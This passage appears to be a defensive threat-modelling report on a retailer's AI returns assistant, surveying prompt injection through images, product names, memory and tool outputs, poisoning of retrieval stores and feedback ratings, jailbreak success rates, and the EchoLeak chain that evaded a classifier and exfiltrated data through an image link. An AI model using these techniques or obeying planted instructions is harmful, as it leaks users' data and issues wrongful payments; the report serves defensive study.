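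"Any action" appears so often because the code doesn't limit a product name to fewer effects than a refund policy. The retailer could change that for the tracking page by using a separate model call, with no tools available, to read the page and return only a delivery status and a date for the code to pass to the main call. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar split between extracting information and using it, and expect it to make the model less likely to obey embedded instructions. The entry for the tracking page would then change from "any later action" to "two values in a fixed form", though the carrier could still supply a false date.

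The rows describe one version of the assistant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating a change to a prompt or policy like any other change to a live system and keeping a record of the versions in use. For the inventory, this means that whoever adds a tool or a field to the context also adds its row, and the engineers take new captures after each release.

### Why transformations need their own column

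A person who checks an input usually looks at the original, but the model receives the version the code has processed. The two can differ enough to make the check worthless.

Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, demonstrated in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that an image can look harmless at full size but contain legible instructions once the product has shrunk it.

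The trick works because shrinking an image discards information in a predictable way. Suppose the code shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by the simplest method, which keeps one pixel from each block of 16. Someone who knows which pixels are kept can control the entire small image by changing about 6 percent of the large one. A person looking at the large image mostly sees the pixels that weren't changed.

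Bicubic scaling, a common method, computes each new pixel from the 16 around it but gives some of them much more weight than others. Trail of Bits chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the heavily weighted pixels there. When the software shrank the picture, the dark background turned red. The hidden letters stayed black because their pixels were largely unchanged, so they became readable against the red.

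In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, using a default configuration that approved every tool call without user confirmation. The hidden text caused the assistant to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's agent. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, the screen showed the full-size image instead of the small one the model received, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image.

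These demonstrations are from August 2025 and came without success rates, and the products may have changed since. The attack also takes preparation because software libraries implement the same scaling method differently. The researchers first sent each product test patterns, such as checkerboards, to work out what it used. They still warn against relying on the choice of scaling method for protection, since such attacks aren't limited to the three methods they studied.

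The returns assistant's inventory has two rows for images, and both list resizing, but resizing poses more risk for emailed images than for kiosk photos. Someone who emails an image file controls every pixel, so they can include a precise pattern designed to exploit the resizing. A customer at the kiosk controls only the object in front of the camera, and the lens and lighting would probably ruin such a pattern before the software resized the photo. Readers have to look at the columns for writers and transformations together to see this difference.

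Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If the system does shrink them, it recommends showing the user exactly what the model will receive. This preview protects a user from someone else's image but doesn't protect the retailer when the user is the attacker, so the retailer should also store the resized image next to the original for the staff who review disputed refunds. Trail of Bits considers explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call to be a stronger defence.

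Text also goes through transformations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend converting documents to minimal plain text, which removes scripts and other active content, but they add that ordinary sentences pass through unchanged. The conversion can even help an attacker. White text on a white background is invisible to someone reading an email, but after conversion it looks the same as the rest, unless the code checks the original styling.

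Splitting text can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage of a policy article promises a full refund and the next excludes opened software, the code may retrieve only the first, even though nobody has altered the article. Condensing text can make a claim look like a fact. If a customer writes that a manager has already approved her refund, the memory entry may say only "manager approved refund", so the next session starts without any record that the statement came from the customer.

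### What the published lists find and miss

Several organisations and researchers publish lists of attacks on AI systems. These lists are better for checking an existing inventory than for replacing one, because most of them classify what attackers do rather than where a particular product takes in data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun come closest to an inventory. They number ten attack surfaces on a diagram of a typical agent, and their table groups attacks under eight surfaces: prompts and content, document indexing, document retrieval, tools, outside services, memory, messages between agents, and the supply chain. The table also lists what an attacker usually needs for each, such as "writable memory" for attacks on stored notes. Separating indexing from retrieval is useful for the returns assistant because a policy editor affects what is indexed, while a customer's question affects what is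 retrieved.

None of the eight covers cameras or other sensors, or routing and sampling settings. The survey also divides a system into a trusted core, whose compromise would undermine everything else, and inputs that engineers should treat as hostile. The core includes private document stores like the retailer's, and the hostile inputs include users' messages, outside content and tool output. The order database is hard to place because it is the retailer's own system but is full of other people's text. Step 2 avoids this problem by labelling each field separately.

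*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a later survey of attacks on agents, lists boundaries to check instead of surfaces. Its seven boundaries include those from memory to session, from agent to tool, and from registry to developer, where a registry is a public collection of software packages or tools. The last one matters for the returns assistant because a developer who installs a package brings in its author's work before any customer arrives. The survey covers only attacks whose security effect goes beyond a bad answer and leaves out ordinary model errors, so it would not cover the misread policy passage.

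OWASP's lists are the best known. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August, replacing the 2025 one. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more power or freedom to act than the task needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
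6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Only four of these (the first, fourth, fifth and ninth) are mainly about something entering the system. The others concern what the system discloses, spends, gets wrong or is allowed to do. Prompt injection alone could apply to more than half of the rows in the inventory, so a team can test the chat box, tick off prompt injection and not learn that sellers write product names.

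The entries about consequences still help check the list of actions from step 1. The five actions there leave out "Unbounded consumption", in which a customer makes the assistant call the model over and over and the retailer pays for each call. "Improper output handling" is a reason to check where the assistant's replies go next. If staff read them in a web console that runs any code it is given, the console is another exit point.

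The ranking should carry less weight because it describes the industry as a whole, and a product that issues refunds has its own order of priorities. OWASP (2026) did check its experts' judgement against data from thousands of incidents, which is better than opinion alone.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun compared their surfaces with the 2025 edition and noted that it had no dedicated category for an agent's memory or for messages between agents, so they had to file memory under prompt injection and data poisoning. The new edition partly fills this gap, but none of its ten headings is specifically about memory or messages between agents. According to Invicti, a security vendor, prompt injection now covers instructions that persist in memory and attacks that cross from one medium to another, such as text in an image. Invicti also says the entry on hidden context, which used to cover only the system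 prompt, now covers any concealed operating information.

OWASP's separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), has one entry for the poisoning of memory and context and another for insecure communication between agents. A third deals with polished explanations that lead a human operator to approve something harmful. If a staff member has to approve large refunds, the assistant's summary of the case is an input to that person's decision, and the customer's words helped shape the summary. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, other entries cover misused tools and inherited credentials. Like OWASP's list for language models, the agent list has little on headers, queues or the clock in a kiosk.

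MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, arranged by the attacker's aim at each stage. The catalogue grows quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques and 42 real-world case studies in version 5.1.0 of November 2025, up from 66 techniques a month earlier. Version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026, and MITRE describes further updates in April.

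ATLAS is much more detailed than OWASP's lists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun matched memory to two specific ATLAS techniques, one for poisoning an agent's stored memory and one for poisoning a conversation thread. They found no single ATLAS technique that matched an attack that spreads from agent to agent. ATLAS also helps an engineer judge how seriously to take a row, because each technique has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. For example, "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

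But a catalogue of attacks covers only harm that someone intends. The outdated Portuguese prompt, the refund rule that lost its exception and the kiosk with the wrong date could each cause a wrong payment without anyone intending it. The inventory includes them because someone can write to them, but a person who started from known attacks would have no reason to look there.

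## How does the map change with who the attacker is?

The inventory lists everyone who can write to each input, but any one attacker can write to only some of the inputs. A marketplace seller, for example, can put text in a product name but can't change a policy article. To find out what a particular attacker could do, the retailer has to go through the inventory and pick out the inputs that attacker can write to.

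A description of an attacker should cover what he can write, what he can read, when his changes take effect, how often he can try, and whether he sees the result. Labels such as "customer" or "hacker" are a poor guide, because two customers have different reach if one of them also sells on the marketplace. The seller can write one short field, waits for the nightly import, and never sees the conversations in which his text appears. A customer in the chat reads each reply within seconds and can adjust her next message, so she can test more wordings in an hour than the seller can in a month.

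What an attacker can read also determines how well he can prepare. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- A white-box attacker knows everything about the AI system, including its training data and the model's internal design.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface.
- A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. He might know the model's design but not its weights.

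They call black-box attacks the most practical, and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker's knowledge of the system doesn't depend on her write access. If the retailer uses a model with published weights, any customer can download a copy and test attacks on it without leaving a trace in the retailer's logs. She then knows the model completely but still has to guess the system prompt. A policy editor may be able to change what the assistant reads while knowing nothing about the model.

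### Three published schemes

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, such as one that labels photographs "damaged" or "intact". An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the "testing data" that the finished model receives. An attacker may also have query access, which allows them to submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction that applies to attackers who can add training examples but can't choose their labels.

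The list for generative AI has four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access and resource control. The last two cover what was previously a single item, testing data. A customer's message and a carrier's page both reach the finished model, but the customer needs query access and the carrier needs resource control. Query access also varies by interface. Some interfaces let users adjust the sampling settings or see the probability of each word, whereas the returns assistant shows customers only its replies.

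*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that order food, assist shoppers and book travel, classifies attackers by depth of access. At the interface level, an attacker uses only the exposed inputs. At the state level, the attacker can change the agent's memory or tool results. At the control level, the attacker can change the agent's governing instructions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead list five classes of adversary, from an unprivileged outsider to a developer.

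The table matches these schemes to the five actors in this report.

| Actor | Vassilev and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Query access | Interface level, through user instructions | External attacker |
| Outside content author | Resource control | Interface level, through the environment | Malicious content provider |
| Supply-chain actor | Control of training data or the model | State level, through tool results | Supply-chain attacker; compromised API or service |
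| Insider | Any of the four, depending on the job | State or control level | Insider or developer |
| Physical adversary | Testing data control, on the predictive list only | Interface level, through the environment | No class |

All three schemes distinguish between people who use the system, people who write what it reads, and people who can change how it works. They differ most on physical attackers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun leave them out, and the other two schemes cover them only if "testing data" or "environment" includes the object in front of a camera.

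The levels in Risky-Bench (Zheng et al.) describe where a change ends up, which can be deeper than the attacker's own access. Risky-Bench places memory at the state level and tests it by planting unsafe entries in the agent's history. A customer of the returns assistant can affect its memory without direct access to it, because the model writes notes about whatever she tells it.

### The matrix for the returns assistant

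The matrix below gives the strongest access each kind of actor has through an ordinary role, without breaking into anything. "Write now" means a change can take effect in a session that is already open, or in the one where the actor makes it. "Write with delay" means the change has to wait for something, such as a later session, an import or a release. Write access doesn't imply read access, as the seller's position shows.

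The carrier counts as an outside content author, and the payment service as a supply-chain actor. The model runs on its supplier's servers, so the supplier receives the whole context. The insider and supply-chain columns each combine many people, and a single policy editor or supplier has only a few of the abilities shown. The last row is new. Anyone who can change the code that assembles the context can alter everything that passes through it, so the other rows cover only changes to the input itself.

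| Input | Public user | Outside content author | Supply-chain actor | Insider | Physical adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Write now | Write with delay | Read | Read | No access |
| Email and attachments | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | No access |
| Policy article | Read | No access | Write now | Write with delay | No access |
| Tracking page | Read | Write now | Read | Read | No access |
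| Delivery note on the tracking page | Write now | Write now | Read | Write now | No access |
| Kiosk photograph | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay |
| Photograph's date and store number | No access | No access | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay |
| Memory entry | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay |
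| System prompt | Read | No access | Read | Write with delay | No access |
| Customer's name | Write now | No access | Read | Write now | No access |
| Tool list and descriptions | Read | No access | Write with delay | Write with delay | No access |
| Product name | Read | Write with delay | Read | Write with delay | No access |
| Warehouse queue message | Write with delay | No access | Read | Write now | Write with delay |
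| Payment service's replies and errors | Read | No access | Write now | Read | No access |
| Browser's language header | Write now | No access | No access | Read | No access |
| Weights and adapter | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | Write with delay | No access |
| Routing, sampling settings and filters | Write now | No access | Write with delay | Write with delay | No access |
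| Environment variables | No access | No access | Read | Write with delay | No access |
| Code that assembles the context | No access | No access | Write with delay | Write with delay | No access |

The public user can write to 10 of the 19 inputs, even though the product description suggests only the chat, the mailbox and the kiosk.

The warehouse message is one of the less obvious routes. A customer can seal a brick in a kettle box and hand it in. The warehouse scans the label, and the queue reports the return as received. Whether two sources are independent depends on who is attacking, so the retailer can use the warehouse record to check a dishonest carrier, but it is weak evidence against a dishonest customer.

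An outside content author can put text into the kiosk photograph by printing it on a box. A seller who designs his own packaging, for example, can do this without visiting the store.

The supplier that hosts the article store can act faster than the retailer's own policy editors. An editor's change takes effect only when the retailer rebuilds the index, but the host answers each search as it comes in. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of a compromised service is a database that begins to return poisoned results to the agent's queries.

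All five actors can write to a memory entry. Even the physical adversary can contribute, if the note mentions what a photograph showed.

### Two weak attackers together

Suppose a seller lists a cheap lamp under a name that includes a false statement about refunds. On his own, he has to wait until someone buys the lamp and asks for a refund, and he won't find out whether the statement influenced the model. A dishonest customer can open a refund conversation whenever she likes, but the assistant can identify her claims as coming from a customer.

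If they work together, she buys the lamp, asks for the refund and tells him how the assistant replied. He changes the name, and she tries again after the overnight import. His text now reaches a session that can issue refunds, and he can learn the results from her. One person with two accounts could also do this.

The retailer therefore has to combine columns as well as read them separately. If reach(A) is the set of harmful outcomes that attacker A can cause, then

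reach(A and B) ⊇ reach(A) ∪ reach(B)

The left side is larger whenever an outcome needs one ability from each attacker. In a backdoor attack, a well-known case, one person alters the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it sees a certain pattern, and somebody later shows the finished model that pattern. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Different people can control the two. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes a similar combination, which plants a trigger in an agent's memory and activates it with a later user instruction.

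### What a public user can do by typing

The public user is the base case because almost any other attacker can become one. A seller, a carrier's driver or a policy editor can open a customer account and gain the abilities in the first column.

Typed messages are the best-studied of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an automated test in which a simulated user tries to override the operator's instructions. OpenAI also tested whether the model refuses prohibited hacking requests when the user tries to get around its restrictions. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, an independent firm, tested an older model, GPT-5.2, with attacks including some spread over several turns of conversation. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a user could get an agent to break a safety rule during an ordinary task. The table converts all the results to the share of attacks that succeeded.

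| Test | Model | How the test counts attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the operator's instructions (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | Average over automated attacks | 0.01% |
| Prohibited hacking requests (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | Share of requests not refused | 8.5% |
| Prohibited hacking requests (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of requests not refused | 41% |
| Jailbreaks, baseline (VentureBeat) | GPT-5.2 | Baseline test | 4.3% |
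| Jailbreaks, several turns (VentureBeat) | GPT-5.2 | Whole conversation | 78.5% |
| Breaking a safety rule in food delivery (Zheng and colleagues) | Average of seven agents | Share of tasks | 20.3% |

The results in the first and last rows are far apart, partly because the models differ. Zheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older or smaller than Astra. The tests also measure different things. OpenAI's simulated user tries to override a higher-priority instruction. In Risky-Bench, the user often makes a request that sounds like a normal preference, or claims a right they don't have. Some agents helped users pay from other people's accounts because the users said they were allowed to. A model can follow the operator's instructions perfectly and still believe such a false claim.

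In Risky-Bench, which is closer to the returns assistant's situation, adding the relevant safety rules to the system prompt cut the average success rate of user attacks in food delivery from 20.3 to 4.6 percent. Having the model reason before it answers was less reliable. It made Kimi-K2 more resistant to user attacks in all three settings, but raised their success rate against Qwen-Plus by 14 to 30 percentage points.

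The retailer can't simply adopt a developer's figures, because they depend on the classifiers and system prompt used with the model. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the extra classifiers it uses in its products. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. Even results for the same model can differ between laboratories. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a 20.0 percent success rate within 15 attempts for attacks by outside content authors on GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reports 27.0 percent.

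### Repeated attempts and long conversations

A customer who fails can try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.01 percent, as in OpenAI's override test, 1,000 attempts would succeed 9.5 percent of the time.

Results for an earlier model show that real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. The formula's prediction is close for ten attempts, at 38 percent, but much too high for 100, at 99 percent. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts on those add little. Even so, a single-attempt rate is a poor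 guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

OpenAI's test of longer attacks uses an automated attacker that reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, including against attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

Long conversations also let an attacker split a request into parts that each look harmless. Each reply joins the context, so by the tenth message the model is continuing a conversation the attacker has partly written. The retailer can limit this by capping session length, or by transferring a customer to staff after several refused refunds. OpenAI does something similar by making Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk.

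### Uploads and profile fields

A customer who emails an image controls every pixel. She can also send several versions and compare the assistant's replies, which an outside content author usually can't do.

Her account name is only a few words long, but it is part of the system prompt, so it carries the retailer's authority. OpenAI's result of 0.01 percent doesn't apply here, because it measures attacks from the user's position in the context. In Risky-Bench's terms, she has moved from the interface level to the control level.

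Zheng and colleagues found control-level attacks much harder to stop. Attacks that changed the system instructions succeeded in up to 84 percent of tasks against two of the models, and their average success rate in food delivery was still 43.4 percent after the researchers added the safety reminder. These attacks used complete false instructions, which wouldn't fit in most name fields, so the figures overstate what a customer could do through her name field. The retailer can remove the problem by placing the name with the customer's messages, or by having the code add the greeting after the model has finished.

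### Ratings that feed later training

Suppose the chat shows a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply, and the retailer uses the ratings to retrain its adapter. This looks safe, because customers can only judge what the model wrote and can't submit training text of their own. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around that restriction:

1. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one.
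2. He gives a thumbs-up when the model produces the false statement and a thumbs-down when it produces the true one.
3. The operator adds his ratings to everyone else's and trains the model on them.
4. Another user later asks an ordinary question on the subject, and the model may answer with the false statement.

The random choice matters because training on ratings makes well-rated replies more likely. If the model never produced the false statement, the attacker would have nothing to reward. If it always did, training could hardly make it more likely. He therefore wants a prompt x for which

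P(false statement | x) ≈ P(true statement | x)

GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43 percent of trials, so the first step works on a much stronger model than the ones the researchers retrained.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker. The false statement described an invented animal. The model chose it in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions before training and 51 percent afterwards, or 65 percent if the attacker's prompt included the target question. Benchmark scores for general ability barely changed, so a routine quality test would probably not have revealed the attack.

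Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the hostile ones. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline in 73 percent of questions after training on 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34 percent when there were no hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share. If so, a larger customer base would offer the retailer little protection.

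The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the standard 2,000 ratings, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time. In 60 percent of its open-ended coding solutions, however, the model produced the security flaw that the attacker had rewarded. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new fact. They describe a second training method as comparable to the first, but its rates were far lower, at 11 percent in multiple choice and 5 percent in open answers.

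The code result is more worrying for the retailer because the assistant can already approve a refund for an opened item, and an attacker would only have to make it more likely to do so. But the assistant retrieves the policy article before it answers, and the experiments didn't test whether a correct document in the context would counteract the training.

The risk also depends on how the operator uses the ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in use, explains why the developers did not train directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictions rewarded flattery. The predictions also favoured long answers over useful questions. The developers kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, and used the ranking to choose training examples. They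 did this to address bias, not attacks, but hostile ratings would presumably also have less effect when the predictions based on them are only one score among several.

The retailer could also limit how many ratings count from each account. An attacker who needs 200 ratings would then have to open many accounts, and a cluster of new accounts that all rate replies on the same subject is easier to notice than one customer who submits many ratings.

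## How do web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs carry influence?

Someone who writes outside content relies on the retailer's code to bring his text to the model. The text causes harm only if it gets through four stages, and he needs to control something different at each.

1. Placement: he puts the text where the system may look. For this he needs write access, such as a seller's account, or simply the assistant's email address.
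2. Selection: the code picks out his text and adds it to the context. He has to match whatever the code uses to choose, which may be a customer's question, a search ranking or a fixed web address.
3. Reading: the model believes the text or follows it. He controls the wording but not the rest of the context, which may contradict him.
4. Action: the model's output becomes a refund, an email or a request to another server. He needs an exit point that the code leaves open to the model.

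The chance of harm is a product:

harm = placement × selection × reading × action

Each factor is the chance that the text gets through that stage, given that it got through the earlier ones. Suppose a planted passage is already in place and reaches a fifth of the relevant conversations, the model accepts it in a tenth of those, and the refund code lets half of the resulting payments through. Then 1 percent of the relevant conversations end in a wrongful refund.

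A marketplace seller's product name reaches the model whenever a customer asks about that product, but the seller has only a few words with which to influence it. A web page's author can write as much as they like, though the assistant may never open the page.

### How retrieval picks a passage

Retrieval compares embeddings, which are vectors of several hundred numbers each. Texts on the same subject tend to get similar vectors, so the code runs a nearest-neighbour search for the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

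A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| |t|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If vectors had only two numbers, a question about returning an opened kettle might be (0.8, 0.6), a passage on opened goods (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on gift cards (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the question's similarity to the passage on opened goods is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to the one on gift cards is 0. The code keeps the k passages with the highest similarity to the question, and the model never receives the others.

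This calculation doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true, but a high score alone doesn't help the attacker. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for an effective planted text in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved text. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it has that text as its context. These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a false statement on its own may not be similar enough to the question for the code to retrieve it.

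Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text P from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

The symbol ⊕ means joining one part to the other. They wrote I first, so that a model reading it would give the false answer. They then added S to make the whole text more similar to the question without weakening the effect of I. The combined text works without a command, so a filter that looks for instructions would find none.

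When the attacker added five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, the model gave his answer to 97 percent of the target questions. He could not read the store or query the retriever or the model. He knew the questions in advance, which is a strong assumption if customers are honest, but a customer working with him can type the agreed question.

### Later tests of poisoned retrieval

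The 97 percent figure comes from a simpler system than many products now use. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The attack it describes, CorruptRAG, plants a single text per question.

Many products also add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG and two other published attacks, RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, with and without reranking and document splitting. They also designed their own attack, CRCP, for the process that includes both steps. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

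| Attack | Retrieval only | With splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The older attacks fail partly because splitting a document into passages separates the words that match the question from the words that give the false answer. Nie and colleagues measured this by comparing the similarity score of a document's best passage with that of the whole document. With 128-character passages, the best passage of a typical PoisonedRAG document scored about a third as high as the whole document. Rerankers also give higher scores to passages that answer the question clearly on their own, which the older attacks were not designed to produce.

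CRCP writes each passage so that it names the subject and states the false answer however the system splits the document. It then adjusts the wording until the passage scores well with both the retriever and the reranker. When the researchers adjusted it for the retriever alone, the success rate fell to 14.2 percent. Reranking therefore forces the attacker to prepare more, using either the reranker's own scores or similar models that he runs himself. But a public reranker was a good enough substitute in the tests, so reranking gives little protection against an attacker who expects it. Four published defences reduced the full attack's success rate from 92.2 percent to only between 69.0 and 84.1 percent.

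A planted text can also do damage by displacing other passages. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines this effect separately from whether a model obeys instructions in the text. If the code keeps five passages, a new one that repeats the customer's phrases can push out the passage that excludes opened software from refunds, even if everything in the new passage is true.

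Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, studied another kind of planted text, which produces the attacker's answer only when combined with a genuine passage. At the retailer, a policy article might allow refunds without a return for any recalled product. An attacker would then only need to plant a passage stating that a certain kettle is on the recall list. That passage would contain no instruction or refund rule, so a reviewer who checked it alone would probably not be concerned.

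They tested a detector that looked for unusual retrieval scores. When the context contained one planted passage, it caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer, but when all five passages were planted it caught none. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of responses that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 61 percent on one set of questions. The model was Llama-3-8B, a small one from 2024, so a current model may handle such a warning better.

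Outsiders can't write to the policy store, but they could if the retailer added sellers' product guides or customers' reviews to help the assistant answer more questions. Anyone can already add to a searchable mailbox by sending an email.

### EchoLeak, from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a chat assistant that searches employees' mail, files and Teams messages for material relevant to their questions. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use one email to make Copilot leak the material it had found. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

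Placement was easy. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee.

For Copilot to retrieve the email, it had to be similar to a question the employee later asked. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, so they assumed it split long emails into passages and gave each its own vector. They wrote a long email with many sections, each with a heading on a common workplace topic, such as leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email when the user asked about various topics.

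The email also had to get past a Microsoft classifier that looks for prompt injections, so the researchers worded the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Once Copilot had retrieved the text, the model followed the instructions to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address.

To send the data out, the researchers had to get a link past Copilot, which removed links to outside websites from its answers but missed a less common way of writing them. They used that notation for an image, because a browser loads images without waiting for a click. Microsoft had limited the sites from which the browser could load images, but the list included a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses. The browser requested the image through that service, which passed the request, with the stolen data in the address,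 to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source.

"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. She still had to ask Copilot a question close to one of the headings. Ravia reports no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the chain would have worked in ordinary use.

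Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, notes that Aim Labs reported the flaw in January and that Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 11. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, records no exploitation by real attackers. Ravia calls the chain the first of its kind in a major AI product, but Willison describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the details are specific and Microsoft acted on them.

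Engineers can close some of the gaps completely, since the overlooked link notation and the Teams service were ordinary flaws in code. They can't fully close the gap in the classifier, because a real email about leave also gives its reader instructions. The retailer faces a similar risk if its returns assistant's chat window loads images, because any reply could then send data to outside servers, even though the model has no tool for loading images.

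### What an attacker needs for each kind of tool output

Copilot searched a data store already connected to it. When a model calls a tool, it often receives text from a source the operator doesn't run, and what an attacker has to do depends on the tool.

**Search results.** A web search ranks pages much as retrieval ranks passages, so the attacker has to get his page near the top. Even then, other results may contradict it. The returns assistant opens only carriers' pages, so the retailer doesn't have this problem unless someone adds a general search tool.

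**Email.** An attacker needs only the address. If the code loads a sender's latest message automatically, selection is no obstacle either.

Coding agents read comments, settings files and descriptions of proposed changes in code repositories, and outsiders can often write all of these. The returns assistant reads no code, but the retailer's developers may use a coding agent to maintain it. A comment in a public software package could lead that agent to change the refund code, and the change would affect every customer after the next release.

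**Compromised services.** An attacker who controls a service doesn't have to compete for the agent's attention, since the agent calls the service anyway. In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) include this case in their tests of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run programs on the user's computer. They collected 131 tools that an attacker could misuse, 18 of which handle money or transactions, and wrote a false result with an embedded instruction for each. In one example, the user asks the agent to check a log file for errors, and a line in the log contains an instruction to download and run a program. The attacker can also choose which victims to target. At the retailer, a carrier's compromised server could return an accurate page for every parcel except one.

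**Messages from other agents.** Suppose the carrier replaces its tracking page with an agent that answers questions. The agent's replies are still tool outputs, but a model writes them from a context the retailer can't inspect. A customer could write a delivery note telling the carrier's agent to recommend a refund, and the agent could pass this on in its own words. The returns assistant would then receive a recommendation from a business partner with no trace of the customer, and a filter that looks for the customer's wording would miss it.

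The danger grows if agents both read and write messages, because a text that persuades one agent to repeat it can reach the next. Researchers demonstrated such self-spreading prompts in 2024. There is less evidence on how often this works, though, because the larger experiments give one agent one task and plant text in what it reads. (A tool's description can also carry instructions, but those come from its supplier.)

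### How often agents obey planted instructions

The largest of these experiments was a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its partners included the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times.

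Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let a contestant write one part of what the agent read. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the contestant writes the body of a marketing email. The contestant succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's final reply kept the user unaware of that action.

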